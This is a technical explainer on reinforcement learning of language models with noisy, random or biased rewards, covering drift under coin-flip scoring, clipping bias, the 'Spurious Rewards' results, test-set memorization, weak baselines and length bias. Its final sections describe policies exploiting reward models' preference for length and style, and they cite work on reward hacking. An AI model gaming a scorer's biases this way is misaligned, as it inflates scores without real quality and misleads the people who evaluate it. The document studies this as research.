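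The lower bound on gradient error in *RAGEN-2* is proportional to the noise variance divided by the reward variance. If the reward is pure noise, the two variances are equal and their ratio is always 1, so making the noise smaller doesn't lower the bound. Without dividing by the rewards' standard deviation, coin-flip rewards of 0 and 1 would produce updates about half as large, and noise of 0.0002 would produce updates thousands of times smaller. This division matters much less when rewards are exact. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removing it had little effect on mathematics problems with deterministic rewards of 0 or 1.

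*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes an extreme case in agents that rarely complete their tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, as often happens, the only differences in reward come from a tiny bonus for predictions. The division turned those differences into full-strength updates, and training collapsed. The same bonus was harmless without the division. Skipping these groups only partly rescued training. The bonus was a systematic reward rather than noise, but the division would enlarge noise in the same way.

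### Two equally likely answers

To see how far drift can go, suppose a policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise, and training adjusts the log-odds z = ln(p/(1 − p)) with a step size of 1. The scorer scores each response by flipping a fair coin.

The derivative of log π with respect to z is 1 − p for answer A and −p for answer B. Its average is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, as the general argument requires, and its variance is

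p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The mean squared advantage in a group is 1 unless all G coins agree, in which case it is 0. The coins all agree with probability 2 · (1/2)^G = 2^(1−G), so E[A²] = 1 − 2^(1−G). The update averages G terms, and the cross terms vanish, so

Var(Δz) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2^(1−G))/G.

For p = 1/2 and G = 8, this is 0.25 × 0.992/8 = 0.031, a standard deviation of about 0.18.

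Suppose the policy gives each answer four times in a group of eight, and the coin flips accept three of the As and one of the Bs. Half the responses pass, so accepted ones get an advantage of +1 and rejected ones −1. The update raises z by 0.25, which takes the probability of A from 50% to 56%. A perfect verifier that accepted only A would have raised z by 0.5 on the same group. The coin flips were equally likely to accept one A and three Bs, which would have lowered z by 0.25.

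Each update adds a variance of at most 0.031, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. After 100 updates, the total variance is therefore at most 3.1, and the standard deviation of z is at most about 1.8. One standard deviation on either side of the start corresponds to shares of roughly 15% and 85%. Steps are smaller away from 50%, which reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6 and gives shares of 17% and 83%. On roughly a third of prompts, the policy would end up outside that narrower range, preferring one answer by more than four to one purely by chance.

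In the same setup, drift dominates for longer the closer the scorer is to chance. Suppose A is correct and the scorer makes both kinds of error equally often. At p = 1/2, the average update raises z by about 0.46 · J. With J = 0.1, equivalent to a ranking accuracy of 55%, this signal overtakes the noise after about 14 updates. With J = 0.01, or 50.5% accuracy, it takes about 1,400, so over a short run this scorer would be hard to distinguish from random guessing.

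The step size of 1 is arbitrary, and a step size of 0.1 would need 100 times as many updates to produce the same spread. The example also gives each prompt its own parameter, whereas a language model shares its parameters across prompts, so noise in the score for one prompt also changes the model's answers to others.

### Why a policy lingers near certainty

The factor p(1 − p) makes the steps smaller as the policy comes to prefer one answer. If all eight responses in a group are the same, the update is exactly zero however the coins land, because the advantages add up to zero and all apply to the same answer. At p = 99%, all eight responses are the same in 92% of groups.

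| Probability of A | Groups with eight identical answers | Typical step in log-odds | Typical step in probability | Updates for a log-odds spread of 1, at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.18 | 4.4 points | 32 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.95 points | 90 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.035 | 0.035 points | about 810 |

A policy that has drifted to 99% therefore stays close to that value for a long time, and it may look as though training taught the policy the answer.

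Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, prove that when a policy is completely certain of one answer, the mean and variance of the usual update are both zero, even if the rewards are noisy. Near certainty both are tiny, so the policy lingers there. They propose a different estimator that adjusts only the parameter of the sampled answer and doesn't subtract the policy's probabilities. Its variance stays above zero, so reward noise produces a random walk that can move the policy away from certainty again. The lingering is therefore a property of the usual update, not of noisy rewards in general.

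The shrinking steps also stop the policy from abandoning an answer completely. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong et al., 2023) shows that under the ordinary gradient an answer's probability falls no faster than about 1/t. The policy therefore keeps sampling every answer, and it eventually finds the one with the highest average reward if there is one. The convergence proof assumes that no two answers have the same average reward, but a coin scorer gives them all the same average. The policy still samples a rare answer occasionally, but the updates do not raise that answer's probability on average.

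### What decides whether drift settles on one answer

Models of this process disagree about where the drift ends, largely because they write the update differently.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, add noise directly to each answer's probability p, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p). This gives the Wright–Fisher equation, the standard model of genetic drift. In their analysis, GRPO gives equally rewarded answers equal scores, so when noise shifts their probabilities, nothing corrects the shift. The noise alone then moves the policy to a single answer, where it stays.

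The two-answer example adds the noise to the log-odds instead, and converting it to a probability multiplies each step by another p(1 − p). At 99%, a Wright–Fisher step is a fifth of its size at 50%, while a step in the example is less than a hundredth of its size at 50%. The Wright–Fisher policy reaches complete certainty in finite time, but the policy in the example never does. Its log-odds follow a fair random walk with shrinking steps, so the policy eventually returns to 50% but spends a growing share of its time near 0% or 100%. The difference may not matter much in a training run of ordinary length, because a policy at 99.9% looks settled either way.

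Some experiments that look like pure drift also involve a real signal. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a small policy with GRPO on a task with three correct tokens. Even when the three started out equally likely, the policy ended up using only one of them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar collapse in a simple setting for GRPO and for REINFORCE, an older algorithm, both without a KL penalty. In the three-token experiment, chance only breaks the tie, and the reward then reinforces whichever correct token is ahead because the policy samples it more often. According to the equations of Rad and colleagues, the strength of this reinforcement is proportional to J, so it disappears when the scorer guesses at random. The experiment therefore overstates how fast a policy would settle on one token under pure noise.

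The baseline matters most for natural policy gradient, an algorithm that corrects the update for the way the policy is parametrized. In the two-answer case, the step in log-odds becomes the sampled answer's advantage divided by that answer's probability, so the steps no longer shrink near certainty. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) studies baselines that are lower than every reward. Every sampled answer then has a positive advantage, so giving an answer makes the policy more likely to give it again, whether or not it was good. The paper calls this committal behavior. A high baseline makes the policy less likely to repeat the answer it just gave.

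Chung and colleagues prove that committal behavior can permanently trap a policy. In their example, one answer earns 1, the other earns 0, and the baseline is negative. The policy then has a positive probability of giving the worse answer forever. In 100 simulated runs with a baseline of −1, between 5 and 22 ended on the worse answer, depending on the step size. The proof requires only a positive advantage for the answer that the policy keeps giving, so it also applies to a scorer that guesses.

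Lower variance doesn't guarantee that the policy finds the best answer. Chung and colleagues construct a case with three answers where the baseline with the least variance can lead to a suboptimal answer, while a baseline with more variance always leads to the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient can fail to find the best answer without a baseline, but finds it with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's average reward and the step size is suitable. The variance is unbounded in both cases, and the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

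GRPO is fairly safe from this kind of trap. It subtracts the group's mean reward, which is close to the policy's average reward, so the positive and negative advantages balance. It also uses the ordinary gradient, whose steps shrink as the policy nears certainty.

With a balanced baseline, even natural policy gradient may keep wandering. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, approximate it by a continuous random process for two actions. If x is the probability of the first action, r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards, and α is the learning rate, the average change in x is

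αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2x)m,

where m is positive and grows with the variance of the rewards. The first term corresponds to natural selection and vanishes when the average rewards are equal. The second pushes x toward 50%, and Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare it to mutation, which keeps rare genes from disappearing. They also simulated rewards with a mean of zero, and the probability diffused like a particle in Brownian motion.

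Their equations imply that, with fresh noise, all values of x become equally likely in the long run if the baseline equals the common average reward and we keep only the leading noise term. The push toward 50% then exactly balances the scattering, so the policy would spend as much time between 45% and 55% as between 90% and 100%. This is a rough guide, since the approximation assumes small steps and natural policy gradient takes large ones when it samples a rare answer.

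The ordinary gradient produces a weaker version of the same push, because fresh noise preserves the average log-odds but not the average probability. In the two-answer example, a correct answer that starts at 12% probability gains 4 to 5 percentage points on average over 100 updates, even though the scores are coin flips. So a small gain in accuracy at J = 0 is not evidence that the policy learned anything from the scores.

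A KL penalty changes the outcome more reliably than the choice of baseline. In Rad and colleagues' equation, any positive penalty gives the policy a single resting point, which at J = 0 is exactly the reference policy. Noise still scatters the policy around that point. If the penalty removed 4% of the distance to the reference log-odds at each update, the spread in log-odds in the two-answer example would level off at about 0.6, or shares of 35% to 65%. The penalty can't restore variety that the reference policy lacks, and *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* concludes that a KL penalty does not increase diversity.

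Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on these equations when the steps are small. With larger steps, though, it can push the policy in a particular direction even when the rewards are random.

Group size affects only the speed of the drift. Raising G from 8 to 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, lowers the upper limit on the spread after 100 updates from 1.8 to 0.6. Without a KL penalty, the limit would reach 1.8 after about 800 updates at the larger size.

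## Experiments that train language models on random rewards

Training with Rad and colleagues' coin-flip verifier left a small code-writing model almost unchanged. But in a better-known paper, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on coin flips, and its accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Researchers have since disagreed about why the policy changed and what the gain means.

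### Coin flips on mathematics problems

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized for mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty and clipping at ε = 0.2. In each round, the model wrote a group of 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the algorithm took eight gradient steps, each on 128 of the 1,024 responses. They tested the model on the 500 problems in MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

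| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A fair coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Biased coins also worked, with acceptance rates of 70%, 30% and even 0.1% leading to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, a group of 16 contains an accepted response only 1.6% of the time, so on average one of the 64 prompts produces an update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives that accepted response an advantage of +3.9.

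The effect did not carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo models stayed flat or got worse when the reward carried no information about correctness. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with the other four rewards but not with coin flips. Rad and colleagues trained a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model, so their flat result at J = 0 doesn't contradict the gain on the mathematics model.

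### A habit that became more common

Before training, 65% of the policy's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The policy could not run the code and instead predicted its output. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with coin-flip rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to 95.6%.

If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for just under half of the observed gain. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding answers that did not repeat any string more than ten times also raised the model's accuracy, so a drop in repetition may explain some of the rest.

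The next experiment changed the amount of code directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language. More code would therefore have lowered the accuracy of these two models.

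Code use does not fully explain the gains even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the researchers withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but the gain from rewarding wrong answers persisted. With correct rewards, code use rose at first and then fell as the policy got better at reasoning in words. The later fall suggests accurate rewards taught the policy something that random rewards did not.

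### How clipping could favor likely responses

Coin flips give an average update of zero as long as positive and negative advantages have equal effect. Clipping can break that balance, because it blocks only upward pushes above its upper limit and only downward pushes below its lower one. With ρ as the ratio of the current probability to the old one, Shao and colleagues derive an average gradient of

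- +μ∇ρ if ρ is below 1 − ε,
- 0 if ρ lies between the limits,
- −μ∇ρ if ρ is above 1 + ε.

Here μ is the average size of the positive part of the advantage, about one half for a fair coin.

This would merely hold the policy near its old position if the two limits were equally easy to reach. But because the limits are ratios, how easily a token reaches them depends on its starting probability:

| Starting probability | Lower limit | Upper limit | Log-odds change to lower limit | Log-odds change to upper limit |
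|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.4% | −0.23 | +0.19 |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | −0.41 | +0.41 |
| 85% | 68% | 102% | −0.98 | cannot reach it |

A token with a probability of 85% can never reach the upper clipping limit, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token at 2% reaches the upper limit slightly sooner than the lower one, which gives a small net push down. Over many batches, the policy should concentrate on what it already tends to write.

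To test this, the researchers removed the effect of clipping by deleting it from the code, enlarging the portion of the batch used for each step, or collecting fewer responses per batch. The second and third changes leave one gradient step per batch, so the ratio is always 1. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens and the share of code both rose. Without it, token probabilities stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not improve on average across random seeds.

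A weakness of the comparison is that the runs with one step per batch also made only one-eighth as many updates. The runs with clipping deleted avoided this problem, but their results varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy by chance. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. Shao and colleagues present clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of the 2026 revision.

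### Simpler policy gradients as a control

If clipping causes the movement, an algorithm without it should leave the policy's accuracy flat. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of them, RLOO and REBEL, stay close to the mathematical policy gradient. RLOO subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other responses in the group:

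advantage of response i = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 responses).

With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which fits the change in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in reward. Accuracy changed considerably under GRPO and PPO, which both use clipping. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues also built a two-armed bandit, a choice between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward the action that was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not. The task involves no language or mathematics, so the bias must come from the algorithm. If the rewards are coin flips, the advantages stay independent of the chosen action even after division by the standard deviation. That division therefore can't cause the bias, which leaves clipping as the likely cause.

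The language model results are less clear. A bias toward this policy's likely responses should raise its accuracy, since its code-style answers are usually better, but accuracy fell in one GRPO run. The setup also used a learning rate a fifth as large as in *Spurious Rewards*, capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and took its training problems from a different dataset.

### Repeated runs with and without clipping

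Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment several times with the original training data and nearly all the original settings. Contrary to the earlier results, accuracy often improved without clipping, and some runs with clipping declined. Tightening the clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.15 or 0.1, with six runs each, did not change the pattern. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy.

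They also found that clipping never applied to more than 0.2% of tokens, and applied to about 0.1% on average. Such low rates are plausible given how the batches work, because a token reaches the limit only if up to seven small steps, mostly on other prompts, have changed its probability by a fifth.

Chen and colleagues calculate from these figures that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The calculation alone can't establish this, because it compares only typical sizes. The unclipped part averages to zero under coin-flip rewards, so its cumulative effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction 17 times smaller that always pointed in the same direction would match it after about 17² ≈ 290 updates. The repeated runs are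 stronger evidence, because they show gains without clipping.

Drift could reconcile the two sets of experiments. The policy's tendency to write code is shared across prompts, so noise from many prompts can shift it on all of them together. A run that happens to drift toward code ends up using it in nearly every answer and stays there because the updates shrink as the policy nears certainty, while a run that drifts away from code loses accuracy. This would explain why outcomes vary so much between seeds and why the successful runs end at a similar level. It remains a conjecture, and with outcomes this variable, six runs per setting can't rule out a modest bias from clipping.

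### Entropy rises or falls with the starting policy

Clipping has a consistent effect on entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Coin-flip rewards don't favor any response, so the rise needs an explanation.

Their first theorem covers training without clipping. For small steps, the expected change in entropy is proportional to

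−η² · Φ · (1 − 2^(1−G))/G,

where Φ depends on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability. The last factor is the one that set the size of the random steps in the earlier two-answer example. For two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · ln(β/(1 − β)).

This is positive when β is between 0.176 and 0.824, so entropy falls on average there. Outside that range it rises.

The threshold comes from the shape of the entropy curve, which is a bell when plotted against log-odds. The curve bends downward around the peak and upward in the tails, so a random step that is equally likely to go either way lowers average entropy near the peak and raises it in the tails. At β = 0.5, entropy is 0.693, and a step of 0.5 in either direction lowers it to 0.663. At β = 0.9, entropy is 0.325, and the same two steps lead to 0.236 or 0.431, an average of 0.333. This result depends only on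 the steps in log-odds being fair, so the same threshold applies to the two-answer example with the ordinary gradient.

A policy with fairly low entropy should thus gain entropy under purely random rewards, at least at first. To check whether this applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. Φ was negative for 358 of them, which fits the rise in entropy they saw without clipping.

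The second theorem adds a term for clipping, which can make the expected change in entropy negative. Clipping concentrated the policy in both groups' experiments, but the groups disagree about whether concentration improves accuracy. On harder problems it did not. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, entropy collapsed, while accuracy followed something like a random walk over 20 passes through the data. In unclipped runs on the same problems, entropy rose, and accuracy again went up in some runs and down in others.

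### Memorized test problems

Making a policy's likely responses even more likely would raise its test score if those responses included memorized solutions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem's text and had them continue it. From this partial text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures were 0% and 2%.

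The gains in *Spurious Rewards* follow a similar pattern. On the 2024 AIME problems, training on coin flips raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 points for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that when the model was given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems. However, each year's set has only 30 problems.

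For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random and called the collection RandomCalculation. They trained on 700 problems and held out 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. Answers often have many decimals, so an exact match is rare, and the correct reward gave partial credit. For an answer a and a true value b it was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

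with a small constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. Training on this reward improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With coin flips, training was unstable and gave at most marginal gains, which faded as the expressions grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers and rejecting right ones quickly ruined performance.

This rules out the idea that a mathematically strong model improves on any mathematics task under any reward. It is weaker evidence that memorization caused the gain on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in more than the model's prior exposure to them. Long decimal arithmetic offers little choice of method, and a policy may have no helpful habit for noise to amplify. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar benchmark problems.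 Recall of a stored answer can't explain that, although familiarity with a type of problem could. When they gave the problems a different story, the model stopped using code.

Wu and colleagues also compared answers before and after training, using a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. After training on coin flips, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They take the higher overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of retrieval. But after training on correct rewards, overlap was also more than twice as high on MATH-500 as on the arithmetic problems, so part of the difference may reflect how uniform answers to MATH-500 problems are.

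They explain the effect by the same clipping bias that Shao and colleagues describe. Memorized answers consist of highly probable tokens, which clipping can only make more probable, while it has no net effect on tokens with probabilities near 50%. The two groups disagree about whether the probable responses contain a useful method or a remembered solution.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for layers that switch the model from reasoning to memorization. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of what the study sets out to explain, since a better method or better formatting would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

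### Understated baselines

The size of the gain depends on the starting score, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. Shao and colleagues tested five prompts on the untrained model:

| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers a program could extract |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
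| From an evaluation study on reproducibility | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| A paragraph of placeholder Latin | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Prompting the model with the placeholder text, which is unrelated to mathematics, brought it within two points of the 70.8% it reached after training on coin flips. After training on correct rewards, it reached 78.5%, almost ten points above the best prompt, while training on coin flips beat that prompt by two points at most.

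Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this argument more broadly. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for untrained models than official releases or standardized evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. They conclude that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce many of the reported improvements without training.

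They compared published numbers and did not retest the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better evaluation. Experiments with different prompts suggest that they would rise less than the scores from before training. When Shao and colleagues trained with three of the prompts, the policies started up to 14 points apart but ended at similar accuracy, so the prompts with higher starting accuracy led to smaller gains. Wu and colleagues likewise found that much of the improvement brought the model up to the score it had before training when tested without the chat template, the fixed markup around a conversation.

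Formatting explains only part of this, because even among extractable answers, about 63% were correct with the default prompt, compared with 82% with the placeholder text. Even if training only restored abilities that a better prompt would have brought out, the low baseline doesn't explain what shifted the policy while the rewards carried no information.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that only strong models benefit from random rewards. They trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, it improved without such a crash. It also made steady early gains on AIME problems, as did the larger QwQ-32B. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little on MATH-500.

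These results show that training on random rewards can improve models other than Qwen-Math, but they don't rule out memorization as the cause. Chen and colleagues write that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but elsewhere they write that nobody has reported contamination in this family. The model also writes long answers, and the runs capped them at 8,192 tokens. If the cap cut off some answers before training, the model could have become more accurate by writing shorter answers, without reasoning better.

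Their theory considers a group of G responses of which n are correct. A perfect scorer would give the correct responses a total reward, measured from the group mean, of n(G − n)/G. Coin flips reduce this total by an amount that Chen and colleagues call damage, which has

mean n(G − n)/G and variance n(G − n)/(4G).

For a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when eight responses are correct but only 1.75 when 14 are. This helps explain why accuracy curves fluctuate less for strong models, but not why those models improve. The average damage exactly equals what the perfect scorer would have given, so the average push toward correct responses is zero however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so the average damage is the same with two correct responses out of 16 as with 14.

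Another explanation for the link with model strength is that noise can only amplify what a policy already does. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly finds that whether such surprising effects appear depends on how well the pretrained model already handles the task, measured by the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts.

### Neutral drift or existing preferences

Where the reward model is guessing and its score is random each time, the policy drifts neutrally, and clipping adds a tendency to concentrate on responses that are already likely. The bandit results and the entropy measurements support this tendency, but the repeated runs leave its effect on accuracy uncertain. Neither drift nor clipping depends on whether a response is correct.

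Concentration can nevertheless change a test score. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time on each of 70 problems and 20% of the time on each of another 30, and its wrong answers to any given problem are all the same. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each problem, it gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, so accuracy rises to 70% although the policy has learned nothing about any problem. With 30 problems of the first kind and 70 of the second, the same change would lower average accuracy from 32% to 30%.

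A higher benchmark score can thus come from a more consistent choice among answers the policy could already give, from a helpful habit, from recall, or from better formatting. Testing on new problems and with several prompts helps separate these from learning, as does a control run with random rewards, which the published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. The original coin-flip run raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points under its default prompt, so a new reward that raises it by 20 points in the same setting has not yet been shown to work better than random rewards.

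## Length, format and persuasion when content is not judged

Random rewards are unusual because most reward models make repeatable errors. When a feature that recurs across prompts, such as length or formatting, raises the score, training steadily moves the policy toward that feature.

### Quality, style and a remainder

We can write the score for a response y to a prompt x as a sum of three parts:

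r(x, y) = Q(x, y) + S(x, y) + e(x, y).

Q depends on how good the response is, and S depends on its style, including length, formatting and tone. The remainder, e, includes fresh noise and arbitrary quirks in how the reward model scores particular responses. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) split a language-model judge's score in the same way, into true reward, bias and noise.

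Good answers are often longer than bad ones, so splitting the score into quality (Q) and style (S) requires a rule. Q is the part of the score that changes when quality changes and style stays the same, and S is the part that changes when only style changes. Where the reward model is effectively guessing, Q is the same for every response the policy is likely to write, so it cancels out when responses are compared and we can set it to zero.

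Training with a KL penalty maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference policy. The best policy, as in the robot example, multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. To see why, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

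β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Gans (2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* and argues that it can amplify the error when the learned reward differs from true quality.

Now set Q to zero and leave out the remainder for a moment. Two responses in the same style have the same score, so their relative probability stays as it was. If 40% of the policy's long answers were correct before training, 40% of them are correct afterwards. Only the share of each style changes:

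P*(style) ∝ P_ref(style) · e^(S(style)/β).

The new accuracy is therefore the average of each style's old accuracy, weighted by the new shares. It stays the same if all styles are equally accurate. It rises if the favored style happens to be more accurate, as with the Python-style answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and falls if that style is less accurate.

Noise that is redrawn each time a response is scored has no effect on this calculation, because the objective contains only the average score. A remainder that is the same every time raises the probability of whichever responses happen to score high. But if that remainder has the same distribution for long and short answers, and for good and bad ones, it multiplies each group's share by about the same factor and leaves the balance between them roughly unchanged.

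### A mild length preference in numbers

Suppose a policy gives long answers 10% of the time. Its long answers are correct 40% of the time and its short ones 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 58%. The reward model can't tell which answers are correct, but its annotators chose the longer response in 63% of pairs, so it scores long answers 0.53 higher. Tilting multiplies the odds of a long answer by

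e^(0.53/β) = (0.63/0.37)^(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds of a long answer | Share of long answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 10% | 58% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 16% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 24% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 61% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 205 | 96% | 41% |
| 0.04 | about 600,000 | over 99.99% | 40% |

With β at 1, the policy's odds are multiplied by the annotators' odds of 63 to 37. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is those odds raised to the 25th power, which turns a mild preference into a near certainty. Accuracy falls by 18 points even though the reward model never scores a wrong answer above a correct one of the same length.

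These are end points, and a real run may stop well before them. But GRPO can make a weak preference act like a strong one. If scores differ only by length and 10% of a large group is long, standardizing puts the long answers 1/√(0.1 × 0.9) = 3.3 standard deviations above the short ones, whatever the original gap was. The standardized gap is at least 2 for any mix of long and short answers. Variation in the rest of the score would reduce it.

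How far the policy moves also depends on how much its responses vary to begin with. Suppose lengths follow a bell curve and the score rises by c for each extra word. Tilting then shifts the average length by c/β times the variance of the lengths, so a policy whose answers were all the same length would not move. With c = 0.001 and β = 0.04, the average rises by 40 words if the standard deviation of the lengths is 40 words, and by 160 words if it is 80.

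### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of an early reward model's benefit came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, with human preferences. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, where votes decide the better answer. RLCD has dialogues with preferences that a language model generated.

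The policies wrote longer answers on all three. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total reward gain came from improvements within bins.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length,

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

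where L is a target between 120 and 250 tokens. Language models playing the part of human annotators compared each policy's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
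| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this measure, the reward models were no better than the formula. The simulated annotators may favor long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the training changed more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote 118 tokens on average and won more often than the longest-of-eight responses, which averaged 141.

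Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference, because repetitive padding would take the policy far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the length-only policies won 53%, 58% and 51% of comparisons. Exponential tilting supports this explanation. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the starting policy's proportions among responses of the same length, so its long answers resemble those the starting policy would occasionally have written. Without the penalty, all responses of the target length are equally optimal, including ones full of padding.

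The length preference came from the reward models, which relied on length to score the training pairs they could distinguish. For most pairs, they had little basis for preferring either response, and the two scores stayed nearly equal throughout training. Where the gap was large, the models usually favored the longer response, and they did so in most of their confident mistakes.

Balancing the data so that the longer response won only half the time lowered the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing, although the model also had fewer pairs to learn from. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length. On Stack, the correlation disappeared and the reward model still ranked 61.9% of pairs correctly. The policy trained with that reward model wrote shorter answers than before training, 148 tokens instead of 203, and beat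 the policy trained with the standard reward model in 57% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning thus lengthens answers when the reward model has learned to score length, but not by itself.

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 partly tested the tilting formula, which predicts that the change in log-odds will shrink to a third. On WebGPT, average length fell from 230 to 120 tokens, close to its starting value. But on Stack it fell only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose slightly. The formula describes a fully trained policy, and some of these runs may have stopped closer to that point than others. Stack answers were also close to the length limit from the start.

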